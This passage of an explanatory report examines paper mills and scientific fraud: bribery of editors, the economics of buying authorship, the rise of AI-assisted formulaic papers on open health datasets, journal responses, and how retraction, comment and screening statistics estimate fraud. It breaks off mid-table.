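A mill can improve the odds by paying an editor. The best-known evidence is a 2024 investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, quoted at length on Slashdot. A broker using the name Jack Ben advertised on Facebook for cooperating editors, posted screenshots of transfers as large as $20,000 or more, and wrote that over 50 editors had already signed on. These claims were part of a sales pitch, so they are weak evidence of what editors normally receive. *Paper mills: the ‘cartel-like’ companies behind fraudulent scientific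 journals* reports that the investigation itself identified more than 30 editors.

Richardson and colleagues cite an offer to pay one editor $3,000 for every paper accepted from a particular mill. Five authorship slots bring in about that much at the BuyTheBy median prices, so a mill that paid it would need to charge much more than those firms do. The $500 to $1,000 that the agency in Nanjing promised would take between a sixth and a third of the income from five slots.

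Two major publishers have confirmed that bribery attempts happen regularly, according to Research Professional News' *Major publishers confirm efforts by ‘paper mills’ to subvert their editors*. A mill may also manage without bribes. The For Better Science blog post *welcome agent cooperate with us* (2024) describes a special issue at the publisher Hindawi whose contact address had previously appeared on a mill's website, and concludes that the mill had organised the whole issue.

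Some brokers recruit people who have no journal to offer. Csaba Szabó, a professor, received an email from "Julia" offering to pay him to help finish and submit clients' papers. He replied as part of a small sting operation described in For Better Science (2025). Such contacts fit the findings of Richardson et al. (2025), who reported signs of a widespread network of editors and authors cooperating to get papers past normal peer review.

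An accusation of bribery can be hard to prove. In October 2026 a well-known Chinese scholar publicly accused the chief editor of an international journal of demanding and taking bribes. The publisher commissioned an outside inquiry and announced that the inquiry had found no supporting evidence. It added that the investigators had invited the accuser to supply evidence but had received nothing that confirmed the allegation. Caixin reported that the scholar then challenged the editor to resign or sue.

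### What publishers earn from acceptance

Even an honest editor may work for a publisher that loses an author's fee with every rejection. These fees can be substantial, and Retraction Watch reported that associate editors of one statistics journal resigned over a $3,000 charge. A publisher that checks papers carefully loses more money, because it pays for the check and also gives up the fee if it finds fraud.

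Fraud can be expensive for a publisher. Too many fake papers can get a journal deindexed, as Social Science Space points out, and authors who need an indexed paper then have no use for it. Wiley retracted more than 11,300 papers from its Hindawi division and closed the brand. It reported losing $18 million in revenue and expected the clean-up to cost tens of millions more, according to Murray.

If each of those papers had brought in an assumed $2,000, the fees would come to $22.6 million. That is less than the lost revenue and the clean-up costs combined, so Wiley would have lost money by accepting the papers. Accepting them might still have looked profitable at the time, since the fees came in long before the losses, and a manager responsible for the current year's revenue may have left the job before the losses arrived.

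None of this establishes that journals with author fees accept more fraud. Of the BuyTheBy advertisements that named a venue, 112 named Elsevier and only 8 named MDPI, whose journals all charge authors. Elsevier is larger, and sellers may mention whichever publishers impress clients, so this is weak evidence either way. It does suggest that mills are far from limited to publishers that depend entirely on author fees.

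### When buying a paper pays

Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, calls the trade organised crime and recommends following the money, in Sami's *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*. For a client, the money comes down to one line:

net gain = aV − c − qL

V is what the paper is worth under the evaluation rule, and a is the chance that a journal accepts it and the employer counts it. The client pays the price, c, whatever happens. The chance of punishment is q, and L is the loss from punishment, including any part of V that the employer takes back. The formula multiplies V by a and L by q because the benefit and the punishment are uncertain.

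Buying pays if the net gain is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for q gives the break-even chance of punishment:

q = (aV − c) / L

If the real chance is lower than this, a client who cares only about money does better by buying.

Suppose a fraudulent paper costs $788, has a 90% chance of acceptance and is worth $5,000 to the buyer if accepted, while a buyer punished by their employer loses $50,000. Only the price comes from data; the other figures are illustrative. The expected benefit is 0.9 × $5,000 = $4,500, or $3,712 after subtracting the price. Dividing that by $50,000 gives a break-even punishment rate of about 7.4%, so the employer would have to punish at least one buyer in every 13 or 14 to make the purchase unprofitable.

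Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The slot is free | 9.0% |
| The chance of acceptance is 45% | 2.9% |
| The paper is worth $8,600 | 13.9% |
| The paper is worth $984 | 0.2% |
| The loss is $5,000 | 74% |

The $8,600 is the corrected value per paper from the invented promotion rule in the previous section, and $984 is the average Chinese bonus for a *PLOS One* paper in 2016. Someone who gets only the bonus has almost no reason to pay $788 for a slot, but someone who gets a promotion may find it worthwhile even if the employer punishes one buyer in ten. If a candidate already has enough papers under a pure threshold, V is zero and buying never pays.

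Price doesn't matter much when a lot depends on the paper. A free paper would raise this client's break-even only from 7.4% to 9%, so the decision would not change much if AI lowered production costs. A free paper would make more difference to the person with only a bonus to gain, whose break-even would rise from 0.2% to 1.8%.

In this example, if the penalty L is less than $3,712, the client makes a net gain even when punishment is certain.

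The formula also helps explain why mills pay editors. Raising the chance of acceptance from 45% to 90% is worth $2,250 to each client in the example, or $11,250 to five of them. A mill that can charge for even part of that added value can afford a $3,000 bribe.

The calculation changes slightly for a quota of two papers, because one paper alone earns nothing. Suppose the pair is worth $10,000 and each paper has an independent 90% chance of acceptance. The chance that both are accepted is 81%, so the expected benefit is $8,100, and two slots cost $1,576. The purchase breaks even at a 13% chance that the employer discovers at least one of the papers. If the two discoveries are also independent, that is about 6.8% per paper, slightly below the 7.4% for a single purchase.

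The real value of q is much harder to find than the price. IEEE has retracted 66 of the more than 2,000 conference papers matched to advertisements, or about 3%, according to Brainard, and journals had retracted five of *Nature*'s 53, or 9%. These rates don't measure q directly, because an author may keep the job after a retraction and an employer can act without waiting for a journal. More retractions may follow. But if employers punished half of the clients whose papers had been retracted and nobody else, q would be between 1.6% and 4.7%, and the purchase in the example would pay.

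### What the formula leaves out

Many researchers who could profit from buying a paper would never do it, because they think it is wrong or would be ashamed of it even if nobody else knew. The formula can include this reluctance as an extra cost, s, which the buyer bears whether or not the employer finds out. The break-even then becomes (aV − c − s) / L. In the original example, a person who would need more than $3,712 to overcome their conscience won't buy even at zero risk. Two colleagues facing the same rule and price can therefore behave quite differently. The formula gives no way to estimate s, so it can't predict how many people will buy.

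Other people may not realise they are doing anything wrong. A survey in China found a "widespread lack of clarity" about ethical publishing, including the use of paper mills, according to Times Higher Education's *Teach students to spot paper mills, Chinese universities told* (2025). Undergraduates who were already publishing often had little access to training in research ethics. A student who has never heard that buying authorship is misconduct will in effect assume there is no risk of punishment, however severe the official penalty.

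Superiors can also push people into buying papers. AsiaNews' *Student Geng’s battle against academic fraud* describes supervisors in some Chinese medical and engineering faculties who treat students as mere "scientific labour". Suppose a supervisor demands a paper and refusing would cost the student the equivalent of $5,000. Buying one then saves the student that amount as well, and the break-even in the example rises from 7.4% to 17.4%.

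The formula treats a 7% chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $3,500, but someone with no savings might fear the gamble much more. On the other hand, a person with no research training or funding may see no other way forward. Brian Perron, a professor of social work at the University of Michigan, told Retraction Watch that paying a few thousand dollars to get on with life can appeal to people in that position.

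Being able to write the papers honestly also lowers V. The candidate in the previous section who would have written both within three years gains only about $1,900 per paper by buying them, after the same correction for Chinese prices. With the other figures unchanged, that candidate's break-even is 1.8%, compared with 13.9% for a colleague who has no papers and would never write any.

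## Establishing what generative AI has changed

Generative AI affects that calculation mainly through the price, c, which covers writing the text, finding or inventing the data, making any images and getting the paper into a journal. AI has lowered some of these costs far more than others.

### Text, data, images and placement

Producing text now takes almost no effort, and most biomedical authors seem to use AI for some of their writing. Lena Holzwarth of the University of Tübingen and others measured how often words typical of language models appear in papers. They estimated that authors had used a model in 52% of the 2024 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and in 77% of the 2025 papers, according to 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*. Their estimate for December 2025 alone was 89%, according to Monnerat (2026), in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*.

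Much of this is probably help with English, since the 2025 estimate was 82% for first authors in China and 28% for those in the UK. The method can't distinguish a paper whose grammar a model corrected from one it wrote entirely, so these figures don't measure the rate of misconduct. In samples of equal length, traces of AI were rarer in results sections (46%) than in discussions (68%). Dmitry Kobak, one of the researchers, still found the use of AI in results worrying, because models sometimes make up data. Paper mills also benefit from AI, because they can produce fluent English without hiring fluent writers.

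How much AI saves on data depends on the kind of paper. The data for formulaic papers were free even before ChatGPT, and free software already did much of the analysis, so AI mainly helps people who can't program. Inventing a table of patients was always easy too, though a model may invent a more plausible one. *A surge of AI-driven publications* (Arzilli, Di Maggio and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 demonstration in which ChatGPT produced a convincing but fabricated medical article, including references and data. That was one experiment with an early model, and it doesn't indicate how often people actually do this.

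Images matter in laboratory biology but hardly at all in survey research. Arzilli and colleagues mention retractions of papers containing AI-generated images, so some of these images have passed peer review. Retractions are a poor guide to how many such images have been published, because readers are most likely to catch the clumsy fakes.

AI companies could make some kinds of misconduct harder again by training their models to refuse to help. But this would do little about formulaic papers, because honest researchers also ask models every day to run regressions on public data and draft introductions.

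Of the costs of producing a fraudulent paper, AI has lowered the cost of getting it published least. Journals still charge their fees, and an editor who takes bribes has no reason to accept less because the paper was cheap to write. Jennifer Byrne, the cancer biologist who noticed the wrong gene sequences, and her co-author Stender expect peer review to become the slowest step once a manuscript takes little time or money to produce (*More science friction for less science fiction*, 2025).

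### Papers from one health survey

The best-documented surge in low-effort papers involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of about 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the data. The latest release has more than 700 variables, which form over 244,000 possible pairs.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that tested one such pair. They searched PubMed and Scopus for titles containing "NHANES", a form of "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and a third settled disagreements. They kept original studies that linked a single predictor to a health condition, and excluded reviews,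 letters and studies that analysed several factors together. This left 341 papers in 147 journals.

| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020 | 25 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

A narrow search found an average of about four papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but it must have missed similar papers with different titles. A PubMed search for "NHANES" alone returned 4,926 papers for 2023 and 7,876 for 2024, though many of those may be sound.

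The main author was based in China for 2 of the 25 papers up to 2020 and for 292 of the 316 after that. The journals had an average impact factor of 3.6, above the 3 that the overworked hospital doctor in the Caixin story thought unattainable. Most of these papers would satisfy a promotion rule based only on indexing and impact factor.

Most of them follow the same template. The authors take one predictor, such as vitamin D, and one condition, such as depression, then report how the odds of the condition vary with the predictor after adjusting for things like age, sex and smoking. Depression has many interacting causes, so in a study of one predictor, what looks like its effect can easily be the effect of another. The same variable can also fill either role in the template, as when one paper used C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to predict gum disease and another treated a high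 level of the protein as the outcome.

Authors often used only part of the data. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on one index of inflammation and found that ten left out some of the available years. Two of the ten studied diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although both could have used 1999 to 2020. Choosing the years gives an author more chances to find a significant result. The ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 runs of consecutive surveys, and a weak association may reach significance in some of them by luck. Suchak and colleagues couldn't tell whether any author had searched in this way, and some of the ten papers left out very little. The one on overactive bladder, for example, omitted only the last two years.

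Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no association. But 28 separate tests give 28 chances of a fluke. Suchak and colleagues therefore treated the papers as one large study and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. This ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank, k, at which the p-value is no more than

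0.05 × k / (28 × 3.93)

The result at that rank and all those above it in the list count as significant. The 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 up to 1/28, and it allows for predictors that are related to one another. Thirteen of the 28 results remained significant. The papers on muscle mass and on a waist measurement both had p-values of 0.008, which looks strong in isolation. They ranked 14th and 15th, and both failed because even the higher of their two limits was only about 0.0068.

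The results of all four depression papers from before 2023 remained significant after the correction, but only nine of the 24 from 2023 and 2024 did. Of the 15 results that failed, 13 had p-values between 0.020 and 0.044. Results tend to cluster in that range when authors keep running analyses until a p-value falls below 0.05, but 28 papers are too few to be sure that happened here.

Suchak and colleagues accepted that the correction is debatable, because nobody knows how many tests were run. If researchers ran other tests and never published them, fewer than 13 results would survive a full correction. A result that fails the correction may still be true. Suchak and colleagues thought many of the surviving associations were of scientific interest, and they did not attribute any individual paper to a paper mill.

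### The same pattern in other datasets

Several of the same researchers then checked 36 health datasets in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026). They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to count the articles that named each dataset in the title or abstract. They fitted a standard forecasting model, ARIMA, to the yearly counts from 2014 to 2022. Their version predicts each year's change from the previous year's change and forecasting error. They then forecast the counts to 2025 and flagged any dataset whose actual count was above the model's 95% range.

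The nine flagged datasets together had 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025 was about 11,400, so 11,577 papers, about half of that year's total, were above the forecast.

| Dataset | Growth in papers, 2022 to 2025 | Country that added most | Its papers, 2022 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER (US public health statistics) | 17.4 times | Pakistan | 1 and 553 |
| TriNetX (patient records) | 8.0 times | United States | 205 and 1,309 |
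| FAERS (reports of drug side effects) | 5.6 times | China | 102 and 843 |
| FinnGen (Finnish genetic data) | 5.5 times | China | 76 and 569 |
| Global Burden of Disease | 3.2 times | China | 427 and 2,389 |
| CHARLS (older people in China) | 2.9 times | China | 442 and 1,208 |
| NHANES | 2.4 times | China | 856 and 4,043 |
| UK Biobank | 2.3 times | China | 463 and 1,596 |
| MIMIC (intensive care records) | 2.3 times | China | 381 and 1,017 |

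The median dataset grew only 1.2 times over the same three years, and papers mentioning genomics, the control, grew 1.4 times. Titles also became more alike. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of CDC WONDER titles in 2022 and 69% in 2025.

Spick and colleagues did not read the papers individually, so they can't tell how many of the 11,577 excess papers are bad. Their forecast is also rough, because it is based on nine years of counts. The case is weakest for UK Biobank, where no title word gained more than about four percentage points and the organisers had released new data that would attract honest researchers. The excess is more worrying for FAERS. Anyone can report a side effect to that system, so the reports can't establish how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A careless paper based on these reports could frighten patients away from a useful drug.

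### Whether AI caused the growth

Neither study measured AI use. Suchak and colleagues inferred it from the speed of the increase, while Spick and colleagues assumed that language models had little effect before 2023 and a substantial one afterwards.

The timing only partly supports them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but the number of NHANES papers in the first study had already tripled that year, from 11 to 33. It rose to about two and a half times that in 2023, and at the pace of the first nine months it would have reached about 245 in 2024, three times the 2023 figure. The growth rate was therefore about the same before ChatGPT as after it. Something else must have started the growth, but AI may well have kept it going, since adding 160 papers takes far more work than adding 22.

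Open data and ready-made code are obvious possible explanations for growth in papers that use a dataset, but easy access isn't sufficient. Suchak and colleagues list five free software packages that fetch NHANES data, one of which has had no new release since 2019. Researchers can also download The Cancer Genome Atlas through a programming interface, yet papers that mention it fell by about a fifth between 2022 and 2025. Easy access isn't always necessary either, because TriNetX is open only to institutions with a licence.

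AI isn't sufficient to cause a surge either, since people working with all 36 datasets had the same chatbots and most of the datasets saw little growth. The surges also started at different times. Papers using NHANES, FinnGen and Global Burden of Disease rose above trend in 2023, those using FAERS in 2024, and those using CDC WONDER and TriNetX mostly in 2025. Spick and colleagues suggest that people discovered the datasets one after another. On that reading, a template that works for a particular dataset spreads among authors, and AI makes each copy quicker to write.

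Briefly's *Journals infiltrated with 'copycat' papers that can be written by AI* describes a 2025 demonstration that AI-written near-duplicates of published studies could get past publishers' plagiarism checks. The demonstration does not establish how many authors use this method.

### Whether clients still need a mill

Generative AI might help paper mills by letting them employ fewer ghostwriters. But the mills might also lose customers, who could use a chatbot to produce a paper themselves.

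Paper mills had grown large before generative AI. Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*, reports that the share of cancer papers with signs of coming from a paper mill rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to nearly one in six by 2022. These signs are only screening flags, but almost all of the rise came before ChatGPT. The mills have since adopted AI, if press reports of ghostwriters producing 30 papers a day are right. They also seem to have kept finding customers, since sellers in the BuyTheBy collection were still advertising in 2026. Those customers would have no reason to pay $788 to be first author if a chatbot could give them everything they needed. A chatbot can't supply a paper that a journal has already accepted, or an editor who will accept one without scrutiny, so mills may increasingly be selling placement in journals.

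There is also evidence of people working without a mill. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, said she was disheartened that some of her colleagues were submitting articles written with AI. The growth in TriNetX papers is more systematic evidence. It was concentrated in US medical schools, and many of the papers were for conferences. An outside business would struggle to access the records without help from someone at a licensed institution, so it is more likely that people there were adding to their own publication lists. Spick and colleagues did not test this. They say it is hard to distinguish a mill's output from that of many individuals using language models, and Byrne and Stender think both contribute.

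Letters to the editor need no data, so AI can do nearly all the work of writing one. The Hospitalist (2025) relays a report in *Science* that journals were receiving masses of poor AI-generated letters and comments. The editor of *Neurosurgical Review* announced that the journal would temporarily stop accepting them. India's medical colleges give no credit for letters, but a rule that simply counts indexed items might. In October 2026 Retraction Watch linked to a report that AI was flooding medical journals with "meaningless" research. Complaints like these are good evidence that editors are overworked, but much weaker evidence of how many submissions are fraudulent.

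An author who works alone with AI is harder for an auditor to catch than one who buys a paper, because there is no advertisement to match with the title, no payment to trace and no group of strangers sharing the author list. AI may therefore lower the chance of punishment, q, as well as the price. In the earlier example, making the paper free barely changed the decision, so a fall in q could easily matter more than the money saved.

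### How journals responded

After *Science* reported on the NHANES papers, the publishers PLOS and Frontiers announced that they would no longer consider studies based on that dataset alone. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that authors must now add either tests of the result's robustness or data from their own institutions. The editor-in-chief of *PLOS ONE* said its rejection rate for such papers had risen from 40% to 94%.

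If every submission had the same chance of acceptance, an author would once have needed fewer than two submissions for each accepted paper and would now need about 17. AI makes it much easier to write 17 manuscripts, and authors can send rejected ones to journals without the rule. The counts by Spick and colleagues stop at the end of 2025, which is too early to judge whether the policy reduced the total number of papers or only moved them to other journals.

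Ide and Nakayama, who work on public health and research policy in Japan, think 94% seems high. They argue that heavy reuse is often a sign of a good dataset, and that journals should leave room for exploratory, early-stage research. They also warn editors not to mistake inexperience for bad intent. A beginner who has never heard of multiple testing may write the same paper as someone who knowingly ignores the problem, and a harsh rule could permanently discourage the beginner.

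Ide and Nakayama would rather control access to the data. Two Japanese internet surveys, one on COVID-19 and one on tobacco, regularly invite outside researchers to collaborate but don't release their data openly. Another option is to require authors to post a manuscript publicly when they submit it, so that their names stay attached to it even if the journal rejects it. Ide and Nakayama doubt this would achieve much. In October 2025 the organisation behind the preprint server OSF Preprints announced that it would suspend its general service indefinitely, partly because of AI-generated content and paper mills.

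Their defence is more persuasive against a blanket refusal than against the statistical criticisms. Requiring local data is hardest on researchers whose institutions have none, however careful they are. But a beginner with no budget can analyse all the available years and state how many associations they tested. Spick and colleagues suggest a more radical approach: treating any simple association in an open dataset as already available online, since anyone can calculate it, and therefore not worth a paper.

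### How false findings accumulate

Stricter journals can slow the arrival of new papers, but the old ones remain. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, offer a mathematical account of how misleading results build up. They begin with the reader, who can see whether a paper looks convincing but not whether it is true. Looking convincing is evidence only to the extent that false papers usually fail to manage it. The strength of the evidence is therefore a ratio:

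chance that a true result looks convincing / chance that a false result looks convincing

In a 2023 experiment, reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's abstracts for genuine ones. Suppose that 80% of the papers a journal receives are genuine, and that 90% of genuine papers and 32% of fakes look convincing. A genuine paper is then 2.8 times as likely as a fake to look convincing, and a convincing paper has a 92% chance of being genuine. If better models raise the 32% to 80%, the ratio drops to 1.1 and the chance to 82%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from how the paper looks.

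AI also makes it easier to run many analyses and report the best, as people who write formulaic papers can do. This raises the chance that a false result looks convincing.

Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term phantom evidence for the gap between the evidence that readers think they have and the evidence they really have. To describe how much of it a field contains, they borrow Little's law from the study of queues. The average number of people in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. In the same way,

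stock of false findings = publication rate × false content per paper × time to correction

The publication rate here covers only papers that contain phantom evidence. False content is how much readers overrate the average such paper, so a badly misleading paper adds more to the stock than a slightly misleading one. Multiplying the averages assumes that the worst papers last as long, on average, as the rest.

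In an invented example, a field publishes 1,000 such papers a year, each with a false content of 1, and correction takes ten years. The stock of uncorrected false content is then 10,000. If AI doubles the number of papers and raises the false content of each by half, the stock eventually reaches 30,000. The field would have to correct papers three times as fast to bring it back to 10,000.

Kamitani and Shirakawa expect AI to raise the first two factors but do little to shorten the third, because correction depends on new data, independent teams and human scrutiny. Their argument is theoretical, without measurements from journals, and the claim about correction is open to question. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his team used a language model as a first filter when they checked more than 97 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found about 4 invented references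 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026, Topaz told 林 (2026) in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He started the project after an AI tool added an invented reference to one of his own commentaries and he missed it despite checking. An invented reference therefore doesn't prove that an author meant to deceive.

AI can evidently speed up detection, but journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Some of those papers were recent, so the share should fall as editors get to them. If it stayed at 98.4%, Little's law would no longer apply, because it holds only when papers leave the stock about as fast as they enter. Journals would correct or retract 16 of every 1,000 misleading papers that the invented field published, and the other 984 would stay in the literature for good.

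## Estimating how many fraudulent papers there are

Nobody has directly counted how many fraudulent papers journals publish. Researchers instead count traces of fraud, and their estimates range from about one paper in 800 to one in ten. Much of the difference arises because they count different things.

| Measure | Recent figure | What it includes besides fraud | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
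| Retractions | 0.12% of papers from 2021 | Honest errors | Fraud that nobody reported or no journal acted on |
| Readers' public comments | 105,325 papers by February 2024 | Small mistakes and unfair criticism | Papers that no critic read closely |
| Screening flags | 9.9% of cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 | Honest papers that resemble fraudulent ones | Fraud unlike the known examples |
| Submissions stopped before publication | About 1,000 a month | Honest papers, and repeat submissions of one manuscript | Fraud that passed the checks |

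### Retractions by year, country and institution

*The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) reports that Retraction Watch's database held more than 65,000 retractions by mid-2026, and gives 13,161 for the peak year, 2023. Retraction Watch attributed the peak to Wiley's mass retraction of Hindawi papers in testimony to the US Congress in April 2026. The blogger prabhakarpk counted 4,544 retractions for 2025 in *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (2026), but Retraction Watch was still entering that year's notices by hand when it testified, so the final total will be higher.

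Raw retraction counts also rise because journals publish more papers. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, therefore calculated the share of each year's papers that journals later retracted. Of the 107 million journal and conference papers they studied from 1992 to 2021, about 31,000 had been retracted. The share doubled every 5.6 years and reached 0.12%, or about one in 830, for papers from 2021.

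*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions since 1997 and found authors in China on 29,867 of them (65%), although China contributed only about 16.5% of the ten publishers' papers. Authors in India were on 4,122 and authors in the United States on 3,251. China's share is 53% if the divisor is the number of country listings instead of the number of papers, so reports that give different shares may still be consistent. After allowing for output, Venturini and colleagues put the rates in China and India at about 4.5 times the world average and the US rate at about a fifth of it.

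RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* lists Jilin University first among institutions with 789 entries, followed by Central South University with 655 and Iran's Islamic Azad University with 642. These figures combine retracted articles with retraction notices and are not adjusted for size. A very large university can top such a list with an ordinary retraction rate, so an auditor needs to divide by the number of papers before comparing institutions.

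Oppenlaender identified 148,508 authors with retracted papers, of whom 89% had one retraction and 1% had five or more. People who bought only the one or two papers they needed to meet a threshold would produce this pattern, but so would innocent coauthors.

### Delay, batches and uneven scrutiny

Recent papers always look cleaner than older ones because journals take time to retract papers. Venturini and colleagues found a median delay of about two years between publication and retraction in the last decade. Suppose journals will eventually retract 12 of the 10,000 papers that a field published in 2025, half of them within two years. Anyone who counts after two years will find six and may conclude that the field has improved. To limit this problem, Venturini and colleagues used data from October 2025 and excluded papers published after 2021. Even so, 0.12% is probably a little low, since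 some publishers take more than four years.

Oppenlaender found large differences between publishers in both the rate and the delay:

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 320 | 480 |
| PLOS | 27 | 1,568 |
| IEEE | 18 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 9 | 643 |
| Taylor & Francis | 6.5 | 758 |
| Wiley, without Hindawi | 6.2 | 940 |
| ACM | 5.7 | 189 |
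| SAGE | 5.5 | 818 |
| Elsevier | 4.0 | 558 |

Oppenlaender's rate for a tenth publisher, IOS Press, is 284. This is probably an artefact, because the calculation uses a total of only 4,032 journal articles for IOS Press, which would mean the publisher had retracted about two in five of them.

Elsevier's low rate may reflect less fraud or less effort to find it. A publisher that investigates a compromised journal will look worse than one that leaves a similar journal alone. ACM, a society for computer scientists, calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". It also keeps the works it has removed in an archive that outsiders can't check.

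Publishers also tend to retract papers in bulk. Richardson, Hong and colleagues found in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025) that most retraction notices now appear in batches of more than ten. ACM issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, after problems with two sets of conference proceedings. In 2025, 1,041 of the retractions that prabhakarpk counted, or 23%, came from the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems*. In 2026, *Biomedicine and Pharmacotherapy* retracted 136 papers after Elsevier's integrity team reviewed it, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers* (2026). The annual total therefore depends heavily on which journals were reviewed that year, and the drop after 2023 is not evidence that fraud declined.

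Scrutiny varies by subject too, but it can't easily account for all the differences in retraction rates. Richardson and colleagues compared closely related areas of RNA biology, using published corrections as a baseline. Corrections affected between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in every area, which suggests that people re-examined the work at similar rates. Yet the retraction rate was about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR and peaked at about 4% for microRNAs in cancer. Corrections are an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because authors often correct their own mistakes, while outside critics may concentrate on areas with a bad reputation. But those critics would have to give some areas far more attention than others to produce a fortyfold gap.

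Checking every paper in a sample avoids waiting for complaints. Richardson and colleagues cite a study that did this and found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014. At least half of those cases looked deliberate. That is roughly 2% of the articles, many times the overall retraction rate. The study could detect only one kind of fraud, and only in papers with images.

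### Public comments by readers

PubPeer is a website where anyone can comment on a published paper. Most comments report a possible problem, often before the journal acts. By February 2024, the site had comments on 105,325 articles, excluding automated comments, according to Richardson and colleagues. At about the same time, Retraction Watch's database had 47,387 retraction records.

*PLOS ONE* gives a cleaner comparison. The journal had published 276,956 articles in the data that Richardson and colleagues used. Readers had commented on 2,241 of them (0.8%), and the journal had retracted 702 (0.25%). Some of the comments will have been about trivial errors, so 0.8% isn't an estimate of fraud.

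The true number could also be higher. The BMJ points out that this kind of review relies on a fairly small number of specialist volunteers. They can spot a duplicated image or an impossible gene sequence from the published page, but a reader without the original data may find nothing to comment on in a plausible table of invented patients.

### How fast the counts are growing

The most alarming estimate of growth also comes from Richardson and colleagues. They assembled 32,786 suspected mill papers from lists that specialists had compiled, mostly by looking for unexpected similarities between articles. They compared the growth of this collection with that of other counts. The other columns in the table are calculated from the doubling times they reported.

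| Count | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 15 years | 5% | 1.3 times |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% | 3.2 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% | 3.5 times |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% | 16 times |

Richardson and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.3 years for the number of retracted papers, whereas Venturini and colleagues estimated 5.6 years for a share of all papers. Adjusting the first figure for growth in the literature lengthens it to about 4.2 years. Different data and periods could explain the remaining difference.

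Richardson and colleagues warn that changes in detection effort could create false trends, and that large-scale fraud may always have existed unnoticed. Suppose, for example, that paper mills publish 1,000 papers every year, and investigators find 5% of them in the first year. Three years later, with better software and more volunteers, they find 20%. The number of known mill papers has risen from 50 to 200, doubling every 1.5 years, while the real number hasn't changed.

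The trend also can't continue for long. If mill papers made up 1% of the literature today and both doubling times held, they would make up all of it in about 11 years. The growth rates are good evidence that known fraud is increasing much faster than the scientific literature and that retractions aren't keeping up, but they don't reliably predict how much fraud there will be in 2030.

### What a flag says about a single paper

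Software can screen far more papers than volunteers can read, but its errors matter more when fraud is rare. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent papers it flags, and specificity is the share of genuine papers it does not flag.

Suppose a university screens 10,000 papers, 5% of which are fraudulent, with a tool that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
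|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent papers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Honest papers | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged papers, or about 49%, are fraudulent. The tool wrongly flags one honest paper in 20, but there are 19 times as many honest papers as fraudulent ones. If the university punished every flagged author, more than half of the cases would involve honest papers.

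A flag from the same tool is more reliable when fraud is more common. If 1% of papers were fraudulent, only 15% of flagged papers would be fraudulent, compared with 82% if the share were 20%. A flag therefore deserves more weight when the paper comes from a badly compromised journal than when it comes from a sound one. An unflagged paper in the example has about a 0.6% chance of being fraudulent, so the tool is much better at identifying papers that don't need investigation than at proving fraud.

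The share of papers with flags isn't the share with fraud, either. In the example it is 9.25%, almost double the true 5%. Someone who knows the tool's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, here 5%. The calculation (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives the correct 5%.

### Screening 2.6 million cancer papers

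The largest screening study is *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, BMJ, 2026). It screened 2,647,471 original cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245, or 9.9%.

They used BERT, a language model that can learn to sort texts into categories. They took the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted papers that Retraction Watch had linked to paper mills and 2,202 papers presumed genuine, and trained the model on them after setting aside an eighth for testing. The model scored each sentence separately and flagged a paper based on its average score. They also tested it on papers from lists that image experts had compiled.

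| Test | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
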